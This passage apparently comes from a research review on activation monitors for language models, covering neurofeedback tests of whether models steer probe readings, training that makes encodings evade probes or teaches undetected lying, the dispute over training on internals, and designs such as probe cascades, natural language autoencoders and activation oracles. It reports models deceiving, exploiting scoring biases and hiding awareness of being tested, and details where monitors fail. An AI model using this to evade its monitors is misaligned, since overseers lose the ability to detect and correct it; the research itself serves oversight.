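When a weak writer, Mistral Small 3.2 24B or OLMo 3.1 32B, wrote the sentences, the readouts of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B hardly moved, even though both subjects processed the whole conversation, including the instructions and scores. If Gemma and Qwen had moved their readouts mainly by processing sentences differently, the effect should have appeared whichever model wrote them.

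The 24 points are limited evidence that a model could evade a monitor, because the model could write any sentence of 10 to 20 words. The text changed along with the score, and the model didn't have to keep up any particular behaviour. Li and colleagues nevertheless expect evasion in practice to be more like free writing than like a fixed sentence, since a model can usually word an answer in many ways.

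### One fixed sentence

In the next experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns. The model wrote nothing itself, so real sessions with the same sentence and instructions differed only in the scores. The readout covered only the sentence's tokens, so the scores could affect it only through earlier, unmonitored positions. The experiment therefore directly tests whether feedback lets unmonitored content steer a reading.

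Three of the ten models showed an effect. The gap between the scores under instructions to raise and to lower them was 1.8 points for Qwen 3.5 27B, 1.1 for Qwen 3.6 27B and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B. For the other seven, the gap was within 0.2 points of zero. The 24 points in free writing were a shift in one direction rather than a gap between two instructions, so the fixed-sentence effect is smaller by comparison than it looks. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted. It was concentrated two-thirds of the way through the network and almost absent at one-third.

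Explaining how the readout worked made no difference to the Qwen models. Gemma 4 31B showed the effect at the last turn only when given the explanation.

The effect is probably real, but two features of the design leave some doubt. Random scores fluctuate more than real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that models may react to this differently depending on whether they are trying to raise or lower the score. They also calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 40 sentences, not the 42 readouts, so the narrow intervals don't reflect how much the average would change with different readouts.

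### Six safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the readouts with monitors for falsehood, deception, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. They chose sentences that each monitor already scored fairly high. In one deception scenario, the model is a pet-shop salesperson who keeps assuring a customer that an unhealthy breed is long-lived. They showed eight models the monitor's score after each of 20 repetitions.

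On average over the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Qwen 3.5 27B could raise it. Compared with the random-score sessions, its score rose under both instructions, but from the sixth turn onwards it was about one point higher when the model was told to raise it than when told to lower it. This happened only when the prompt didn't reveal what the monitor detected. In three other models, the gap between the instructions was reversed, by up to one point. This occurred mostly when the prompt named the concept and suggested an internal strategy, in which case feedback tended to raise the score of models told to lower it.

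Letting the models reason before each repetition didn't produce lasting control either. Qwen 3.5 27B had a gap of up to 5 points in the expected direction on turns 2 to 5, but from turn 7 the gap was reversed. In one of its reasoning traces, the model treats a score of 34 as a mark for how well it followed the instruction to repeat the statement. A model that misreads the score this way isn't trying to change its activations, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could.

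Even a successful reduction would have been weak evidence of concealment, because the researchers inserted the deceptive sentence and the model didn't have to work out a deception itself.

The monitors' scores on an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A threshold set on single replies could therefore give very different results late in a repetitive conversation, even if the model wasn't controlling its activations.

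### Why direct instructions have larger effects

When Kowalski and colleagues told models to think about a named concept, linear probes with a 1% false positive rate detected nearly every trial, except in the two newest architectures. The effects Aoki and colleagues found were all smaller than half a standard deviation. If readings follow a bell curve, such a probe would detect only about 3% of trials with a shift of half a standard deviation.

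Much of the difference probably comes from what the prompt provides. An instruction to think about bread includes a word that attention can copy, but a score of 61 does not. The model has to remember how earlier scores varied, guess what changed in its activations, and reproduce that change without changing its text. Li and colleagues' examples fall somewhere in between, because 256 labelled sentences make the concept of morality almost explicit. The implicit control they report may be more like the copying task than like neurofeedback in people.

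The measures also capture different effects. Baldelli and colleagues subtract the results of sessions with random scores from those of sessions with real scores, and both contain the same instructions. If a model lowered a monitor's reading as soon as the prompt asked it to, the reduction would appear in both sets of sessions and cancel out. They found that real scores didn't help models lower the reading, but this doesn't show how much the instruction lowered it by itself.

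Both lines of work find that raising a reading is easier than lowering it. Raising one only requires adding content, which most activations have room for, while lowering one below its usual level requires the model to counteract whatever the sentence evokes. A false statement may evoke its falsehood each time the model processes it.

### What small models leave unsettled

Baldelli and colleagues regard neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper limit on this kind of threat, because the model gets a monitor's exact score after every attempt. A deployed model would rarely see such scores. But the limit applies only to the models tested, which had 9 to 32 billion parameters, and to learning within one conversation.

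Size doesn't predict the effect well among these models, since Qwen3 32B showed no control and the smaller Qwen 3.5 27B showed the most. Skill at learning from scores may predict it better. Of the five models tested in both of the first two experiments, the two that learned to move scores by writing were also the only two that moved them with the sentence fixed. Five models are too few to establish a link, and Gemma 4 31B did better than Qwen 3.5 27B when writing but worse with the sentence fixed. If the link is real, stronger models could have more control because they learn better from context. Testing this on the leading closed models requires access to their activations, so their developers would have to run the experiment or let others run it.

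Practice may also matter. People have learned to control the firing of single neurons through neurofeedback, but Li and colleagues point out that such experiments usually last hours or days, long enough for the connections between neurons to change. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a change to its weights, which none of these experiments on models allowed.

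## What training does to monitored representations

If developers include a monitor's score in the training objective, training adjusts the model's weights to improve that score. The model may stop the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, or it may continue the behaviour but represent it with patterns of activations that the monitor is less able to detect.

A small change can move an encoding. The linear probe with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives the activation (2, 5, 1) a score of 2.0. The shortest move that lowers the score to 1.0 is one unit against the probe's direction, to (1.4, 5, 0.2). Suppose a later layer triggers a harmful answer whenever the middle number exceeds 3. The middle number is still 5, so the model still gives the harmful answer, but a monitor with a threshold of 1.5 no longer flags the activation. Lowering the middle number to 3 or below, or changing the later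 layer, would stop the harmful answer, but the probe's score doesn't depend on either.

In a real model, the behaviour may depend partly on the direction that the probe reads, so lowering the probe's score can also weaken the behaviour. Researchers need a separate measure of the behaviour to tell whether it has weakened or only the score has fallen. If the behaviour continues, they can train a new linear probe on the finished model's activations to help find where the encoding went. If the new probe detects what the old one misses, the encoding has moved to another direction. If neither detects it, the encoding may have changed so that no linear probe can detect it.

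### How a monitor enters training

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) distinguishes several ways of using activations in training. The most direct is to add a probe's score to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The training algorithm can then compute the score's gradient, which is how much the score would change with each weight, and adjust the weights accordingly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and the algorithm makes answers that receive high rewards more likely. A monitor's verdict can be part of the reward, but the algorithm then receives only the verdict, not how each weight affected it.

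These two methods act on different parts of the problem. When the weights change a little, the monitor's average score changes for two reasons:

*change in average score = effect of writing different answers + effect of processing the same answers differently*

Standard reinforcement learning optimizes only for the first effect. It treats the reward as a fixed property of each answer, even when the reward comes from the model's own activations. Passing a gradient through a probe, on answers the model has already written, optimizes only for the second effect. It changes how the model processes those answers, which changes what the model writes only as a side effect.

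We should therefore expect gradients to obfuscate activations faster than reinforcement learning does, and reinforcement learning to favour answers whose wording the monitor misses. Rewarding some answers also shifts activations, though, because the same weights determine which answer the model gives and how it processes that answer. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach language models to evade some activation monitors while their visible behaviour stays largely the same. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models can learn to evade activation monitors that weren't used in their training.

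Most training doesn't use an activation monitor, so nothing pushes the monitor's score in a particular direction. The score can still change, because the new weights produce different activations and the model may rely on different activations than before.

### What a penalty for drifting does

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. In reinforcement learning, the objective becomes

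*reward − β × KL divergence*

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power of (reward/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the original model tells the truth 90% of the time and lies 10% of the time. The truth earns a reward of 1, and a lie the monitor misses earns 2. With a strong penalty (β = 2), the best model lies about 15% of the time. With a weak penalty (β = 0.2), it lies about 94% of the time. The strong penalty keeps the model close to the original, which helps only if the original was mostly honest. If the original model had lied 90% of the time, the best model at β = 2 would lie about 94% of the time.

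The penalty compares only the models' output probabilities. Activations can change without increasing the penalty if the outputs stay the same, so it doesn't directly prevent a behaviour's encoding from moving.

### Lie detectors that help to label training data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a setting where labelers prefer a deceptive answer unless a lie detector alerts them. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The app's log records that it recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users, but the deceptive answer denies any incident.

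Cundy and Gleave's detector was a linear probe at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie. With these rewards, the detector made lying riskier but did not remove the incentive to lie, because the simulated labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time.

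Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers that it didn't write.

With GRPO, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% were deceptive when it caught 57%. Most of the increase occurred at detection rates between 70% and 80%. With DPO, the model's deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. This is probably because GRPO samples many answers to the same question, so the model can learn which kinds of lie go unpunished, while DPO uses only one pair of answers per question. The model trained with DPO seemed to learn roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not how to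 tailor a lie to the detector.

The penalty for drifting mattered most when the detector was weak. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised the penalty's weight, β, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, changing β made much less difference. At very low values of β, the model's answers also collapsed into a single template.

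The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. A developer who wants few false alarms might therefore choose a threshold at which training produces a model that lies, even though allowing slightly more false alarms would have produced an honest one.

These results concern wording more than hidden activations. The detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could lower a score only by changing what it wrote, not how it processed its own lie. The models in the free-writing experiments similarly learned which sentences moved a score. The evasion was also incomplete. Nearly all of the GRPO model's lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false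 alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on answers from other sources, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. They don't know whether these conditions would be enough for much larger models. Detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow, but larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters and had learned to be honest before the experiment began.

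### Passing gradients through probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes as the only signal for making models safer. To reduce harmful answers, they started with a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal behaviour had been removed by editing and a Mistral 7B model without a moderation mechanism. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations at every token, and the gradient passed through the probe to the model's weights. They penalised drift only on harmless exchanges, to protect ordinary skills without also preserving harmful answers.

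When the probes stayed fixed, they soon stopped detecting harmfulness during training, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The harmfulness of their answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and type of probe. New probes still detected harmfulness in the activations. The encoding had moved away from the fixed probes while the behaviour continued, and it remained linear.

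Libon and colleagues then retrained the probes on the current model's activations after each step. This time harmful compliance fell substantially, and the selected versions kept at least 95% of their original performance on general benchmarks. The same approach made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Because the probe is retrained to follow the encoding, moving the encoding lowers the loss only briefly, so changing the behaviour may be the easier way to reduce it.

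The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model explained how to cook a "bomb dish", chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from the Mistral model, broke down into disrupted text. Training against a probe can penalise signs of harm without specifying a good answer. The honesty training produced coherent answers, so incoherence isn't inevitable.

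Retraining the probes could have taught the models to hide harmfulness from every linear probe, but new probes still worked. Their AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. However, this test used prepared examples like those the researchers had used to train the probes. It shows that the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would detect whatever harmful behaviour survived the training.

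*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) also found that new probes could recover high accuracy after training. Probe-based preference training preserved probe accuracy better than classifier-based methods did. Training against a varied set of probes added little, which suggests that, for toxicity, the ability to retrain a probe mattered more than the number of probes.

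### Training that never uses the monitor

Training can weaken the link between a monitor's readings and the model's behaviour even when the monitor plays no part in that training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families became worse at refusing harmful requests after further training on 1,600 harmless examples per run. A linear probe could still detect from their activations whether a request was harmful. A monitor for harmful requests could therefore keep working after such training, but its readings would be less useful for predicting whether the model will refuse.

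*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) reports a case where the opposite happened. Mosafer trained four small base models with DPO on 2,424 pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. To measure whether the J-lens showed recognition of danger, Mosafer applied it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Mosafer counted the safety-related words among the lens's top 100 at each layer, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones. The recognition score is the AUROC of these weighted counts for telling dangerous prompts from safe ones, so 0.5 is chance.

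| Model's parameters | Refusal rate before and after | Recognition score before and after | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.00 → 0.64 | 0.668 → 0.758 | 3 |
| 360 million | 0.02 → 0.64 | 0.489 → 0.513 | 3 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.05 → 0.96 | 0.728 → 0.541 | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.28 → 0.99 | 0.537 → 0.634 | 1 |

In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, training produced near-perfect refusal, while the lens's detection of danger fell almost to chance. A practised refusal might be able to run outside J-space, as line-break counting in Claude seemed to do. Mosafer also reports that a linear probe could distinguish dangerous from safe prompts almost perfectly in both refusing and complying models, so a low lens score doesn't mean the information is missing.

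This is weak evidence for a general effect of safety training. The drop comes from one training run, and recognition rose in the other three models, though only slightly at 360 million parameters. The result also depends on which words count as safety-related. When Mosafer rescored the data with random halves of the word list, the score was lower after training in only 105 of 200 attempts. All four models are very small by current standards. In a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the released chat version scored 0.965 on recognition and the base version scored 0.582. Those versions differ in much more than refusal training, but the comparison gives no sign that safety training makes danger harder to detect with the lens at that size.

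Mosafer repeated the training with a penalty on harm-related words in the lens's readout. At each size, refusal and recognition were almost the same as without the penalty. These runs used only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak, so the result doesn't show that the lens can withstand training pressure.

Ordinary training can also make a readout more informative. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with the same model after chat training. In the trained model, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. When the trained model played a character other than Claude, the readout also marked its answers as fictional.

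### Training that makes behaviour depend on readable content

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to design a training method. The lens shows what an activation makes the model more likely to say later, and the earlier swaps suggested that the model also uses this content when it reasons. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation might change how it acts in it, even if it never says it.

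In Gurnee and colleagues' method, counterfactual reflection training, the model learns to state ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The training doesn't directly reward ethical behaviour in uninterrupted situations, but the model behaved measurably better in them. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. When they removed these implanted concepts from J-space, most of the improvement disappeared.

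The ablation showed that the readable concepts helped produce the better behaviour. This matters because training could have taught the model to display the right words without using them. But after this training, "honest" in the readout isn't strong evidence of honesty, because the training makes such words more likely to appear. The experiment also doesn't establish whether any remaining bad behaviour became easier to detect.

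Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, made a model depend on numbers in its activations that they had chosen in advance. In Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, they reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each activation as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be on whenever an answer requires the concept, even if nobody has named it. For example, a question about the world's most popular domestic pet should turn on the flag for dogs.

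In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui wrote the correct flag values into every layer while the model learned to predict text. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and added a loss for any difference between the model's own values and the correct ones. The model learned to set the flags reliably from the fifth layer onwards.

The model also came to use the flags. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and forced the flag for animals on and the one for dogs off, the model wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the flags for programming, animals and dogs all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. Information about the five concepts also became harder to find outside the flags. Probes on the other 3,056 numbers in the activations identified the concepts with an average accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for probes on the full activations before training. For finance,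 a concept without a flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%.

Ye and Cui explain this by efficiency. If a concept is always available in one place, a second copy takes up capacity that the model could use for something else. The first stage of training probably also contributed, because it gave the model perfectly accurate flags and let it build later computation around them. Reserving 16 numbers raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 128 raised it to 12.22.

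This is roughly the opposite of obfuscation, because the model's behaviour comes to depend more on the part the monitor reads. But a lot of information remained outside the flags, and the model had no reason to hide whether it was writing about dogs. Developers would also need reliable labels for each concept, which are much harder to get for scheming than for a topic like pets. Nobody has shown that such flags would stay accurate if later training rewarded a behaviour they exposed.

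### The dispute over training on internals

Many AI safety researchers oppose using interpretability tools in training at all. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, later called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools that read its internals to detect misbehavior.

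The argument became more pressing in early 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire made a public case for using these tools during training. Goodfire compares current training to a control system without feedback, in which developers train a model, evaluate it and then guess what to change. It wants to steer training while it is under way. A critic quoted in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) replied that the selection pressure would move into the parts of the model that developers don't understand. If monitoring covers only part of the model, training would then remove the behaviour from that part and leave it in the rest.

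Nanda disagrees with a blanket ban on research. He argues that all alignment training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Activations may also make some goals easier to specify, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. A monitor used in training only has to make evasion harder than good behaviour, not impossible, because training tends to favour the easier way to earn reward.

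The experiments with lie detectors and updated probes fit this last point. Models with the same incentive to lie became honest or deceptive depending on the detector's accuracy, the training method and the penalty for drifting. But a developer has to know in advance which route will be easier, and with GRPO a modest fall in detection rate was enough to change which one was.

Nanda worries less about training against a probe with rewards than with gradients, because a reward contains no information about how to change the activations. A commenter on his post expects the reverse, arguing that gradients mostly train a model to avoid one particular probe, while evasion learned from rewards may work against more of them. Nanda and another commenter also disagree about how soon this could matter. Nanda thinks adding probes to the training of leading models would be too disruptive without a large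 benefit, while the commenter estimates that the engineering would take a few days.

Nanda is mainly concerned about probes that developers keep retraining, because this puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind. If a fixed probe fails, developers can probably train another. He acknowledges that retraining would probably make the method more effective. Libon and colleagues later found that it did, and that new linear probes still worked. Their result is evidence against his concern at the scale they tested. Much longer training, or a model with stronger reasons to continue the behaviour, could still cause the loss of readability he fears.

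Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with the critics about language models. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, considers the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless interpretability improves so much that problematic thoughts can't go undetected. He defends a different design based on the human brain. In his account, people learn beliefs and desires through separate processes. Believing that a friend is suffering can trigger an unpleasant reaction that changes what a person wants without directly changing the belief.

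An AI built this way could use a monitor of its beliefs to train its desires without directly training the beliefs to evade the monitor. Current language models don't have this separation, since the same weights serve both purposes. Byrnes also accepts that if the system happens to think of a deceptive plan that the monitor misses, the reward will still make that plan more likely next time.

A possible compromise is to train against some monitors and keep others for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) supports this with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose 90 of 100 training recipes produce misaligned models and the other 10 produce aligned ones, and 90% of aligned models pass a test while 90% of misaligned models fail it. If developers discard every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.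 If they instead penalise failure during training, and evasion takes only a small change to the weights, nearly every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

Discarding models is expensive because only 18 of the 100 recipes pass, so developers would need between five and six full attempts on average. It also makes the test somewhat less informative, because developers who revise their recipes after each failure are selecting for models that pass, though much more slowly than training would.

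In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen says the central issue is having a held-out detector. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and the activations, but one who trains on activations has no deeper layer of evidence to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt useful methods unless someone has proved that they cause obfuscation, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that "activations" covers many kinds of evidence. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or activation oracles may still work, and probes for other concepts may be unaffected.

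A held-out monitor adds less if it fails in the same cases as the monitor used in training. A second linear probe with the same labels, layer and token positions could miss a behaviour for the same reason as the first, even though the model's training never used the second probe. A monitor that reads other parts of the activations is more likely to detect representations that the first probe no longer detects.

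## Monitors that cover more of the activations

Developers can widen a monitor's coverage by giving a classifier more activations to score. They can also train a second language model to describe activations in words, so nobody has to choose in advance which concepts to look for. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that reading more activations can only raise the limit on what a monitor could learn, but a given monitor may get no closer to that limit.

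### More layers, more tokens and nonlinear patterns

A probe that reads several layers can detect content that one layer writes and a later one erases. Reading several layers also helps when nobody knows which one carries the clearest signal. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) trained linear probes to recognise false premises in prompts to Minerva-7B, a 32-layer Italian and English model. Accuracy peaked at 77% at layer 10 and was only about 61% in the later layers chosen for the main audit.

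The main drawback of monitoring more of the activations is that the probe needs more training data. If each activation has 5,000 numbers, a probe on six layers has 30,000 weights to fit, compared with 5,000 for a probe on one layer. It is usually trained on the same labelled examples, so it is more likely to rely on accidental features of them.

A monitor that reads more tokens also needs a way to combine their scores. Averaging can dilute a few high scores. Taking the maximum avoids this but produces more false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a monitor that takes the maximum would flag about 10% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000.

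An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes a score and a relevance value for each token, turns the relevance values into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the scores. The weights usually come from a softmax, so they depend on the length of the text. If one token has a relevance value of 5 and all the others have 0, its weight is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *n* − 1) in a text of *n* tokens. That is 60% in a 100-token text but 1.5% in a 10,000-token text, so a probe that works on short texts can miss the same evidence in a long one.

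Nonlinear probes can detect relationships between directions. Suppose a behaviour occurs when two numbers in the activation have the same sign, so the monitor should flag (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each pair averages to (0, 0), so any linear probe gives both pairs the same average score and can't separate them, but a small MLP can. More flexible probes need more examples, though, and may compute a property from other information in the activation even if the model never computed it.

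### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked largely on the errors that probes on Gemini make with long prompts. They developed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens and tested them on conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and attacks adapted to the monitor. The new designs helped with long prompts, but a probe also needed varied training data to work across all these settings. Pairing the probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the compute used.

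Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Classifiers that use little computation screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to classifiers that use more. The system combines linear probes with separate models that read the text, so it doesn't depend on activations alone. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier they compared it with, and refused 0.05% of production traffic. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 also send suspected cases to a second check.

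These cascades can achieve a low false-positive rate without much compute. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones it receives, the system catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. However, the second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so a more capable second classifier doesn't help if unmonitored computation lowers the first probe's reading enough for it to miss a harmful exchange. A text classifier that scores every exchange alongside the probe would protect better against this, but would use more compute.

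### How a natural language autoencoder works

A linear probe needs labels, and the J-lens returns single tokens. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels and writes a short description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several Claude models, each from two copies of the model they wanted to monitor.

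The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in its prompt in place of one token's embedding and writes the description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the NLA reads, and a learned map turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

Training began with summaries because an untrained copy produces nonsense when an activation replaces a token. The researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarized what a language model might be thinking about at that point. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

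In the next stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time to reduce its error on these descriptions. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)*

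If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the average squared error is 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The measured FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

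An NLA can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

But each description covers one activation at one layer, and the choice of layer matters. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the model audited with the J-lens, secretly exploited supposed scoring biases. Descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the model included the idea of exploiting those biases. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through included particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers also scaled every activation to the same length, so these NLAs can't detect anything that depends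 on length.

The compute required also limits coverage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer takes about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes substantial compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

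Operators therefore have to sample tokens and may miss the important ones. To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its text. But on a blackmail evaluation, the NLA showed less recognition than the model's own text. If a remark about being tested takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token answer, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it 78% of the time. Even descriptions of the tokens next to such remarks didn't mention the test, so denser sampling may not solve the problem.

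### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Developers usually make one by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the monitored model. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder token for the activation. In the version that Denamganaï describes, the oracle's own activation *r* at the placeholder changes after an early layer to

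*r + |r| × h/|h|*

where *h* is the monitored activation and the bars denote length. The added part has the direction of *h* and the length of *r*. If *r* has length 10 and *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle adds (6, 8).

The oracle then trains on questions with known answers. Some are about a system prompt that was in the monitored model's context but not the oracle's, some are yes-or-no classifications, and others require the oracle to name the tokens just before or after the activation. For oversight, it has to generalise from these to questions whose answers nobody knows.

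A short answer takes less compute than a full description, but the question gives the oracle a cue for guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please a user if the written reasoning didn't mention the user. The oracle did better on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting, before it showed in the text, that someone had subtly altered the activations.

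Covering more layers has not fixed this so far. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) gave oracles activations from more layers, improved their conversation data, trained them on text the monitored model had written, and changed the formula for inserting activations. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Both kinds of reader are also language models with knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) shows that existing benchmarks for such readers can be solved using only the monitored model's input text, and that the readers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reader got it from the activation.

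### Content that the model doesn't report

Inserting a concept that isn't in the text avoids this problem. One researcher did this with Llama 3.3 70B and an NLA that Anthropic had released for layer 53 of that model. The experiment also tested whether the NLA could read content outside J-space, using concepts such as elephants, secrecy and loneliness.

The researcher split each concept's vector into the part within the span of a J-lens's strongest directions and the part outside it. This split only approximates J-space, because the span is a linear subspace and J-space isn't. The researcher scaled each part to the size of the original vector, inserted it into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With 2,000 directions, the model named the concept from the inside part 80% of the time and never from the outside part, although the outside part held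 about 70% of the vector's variance. The NLA named the concept from either part every time.

Across 32 trials, the outside part made the concept's word far more likely in the model's predictions for neutral text, though the model never reported the concept. In another 12 trials, the researcher combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another. The model named a concept three times, always the inside one, while the NLA named both in every trial.

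The NLA is unlikely to have guessed the concepts from the text, because it named none when the researcher inserted nothing or a random direction. In a further test with identical neutral text and a weaker injection of the whole vector, it named the concept in 46% of trials with the injection and in none without it. This lower rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, where a concept of interest may be only a small part of an activation.

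The boundary is the weakest part of the experiment. With 200 directions and 16 concepts, the result was reversed, and the model named the outside part about half the time and never named the inside part. The researcher then tried other boundaries and chose 2,000 after seeing the results, so the clean separation partly reflects that choice. The experiment also used the model's own reports for comparison rather than a J-lens, which might have read some of the outside part. All the concepts were inserted artificially. In a preliminary test of a natural skill, counting the characters in a line, the NLA never gave the exact count.

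### Whether descriptions separate true from false

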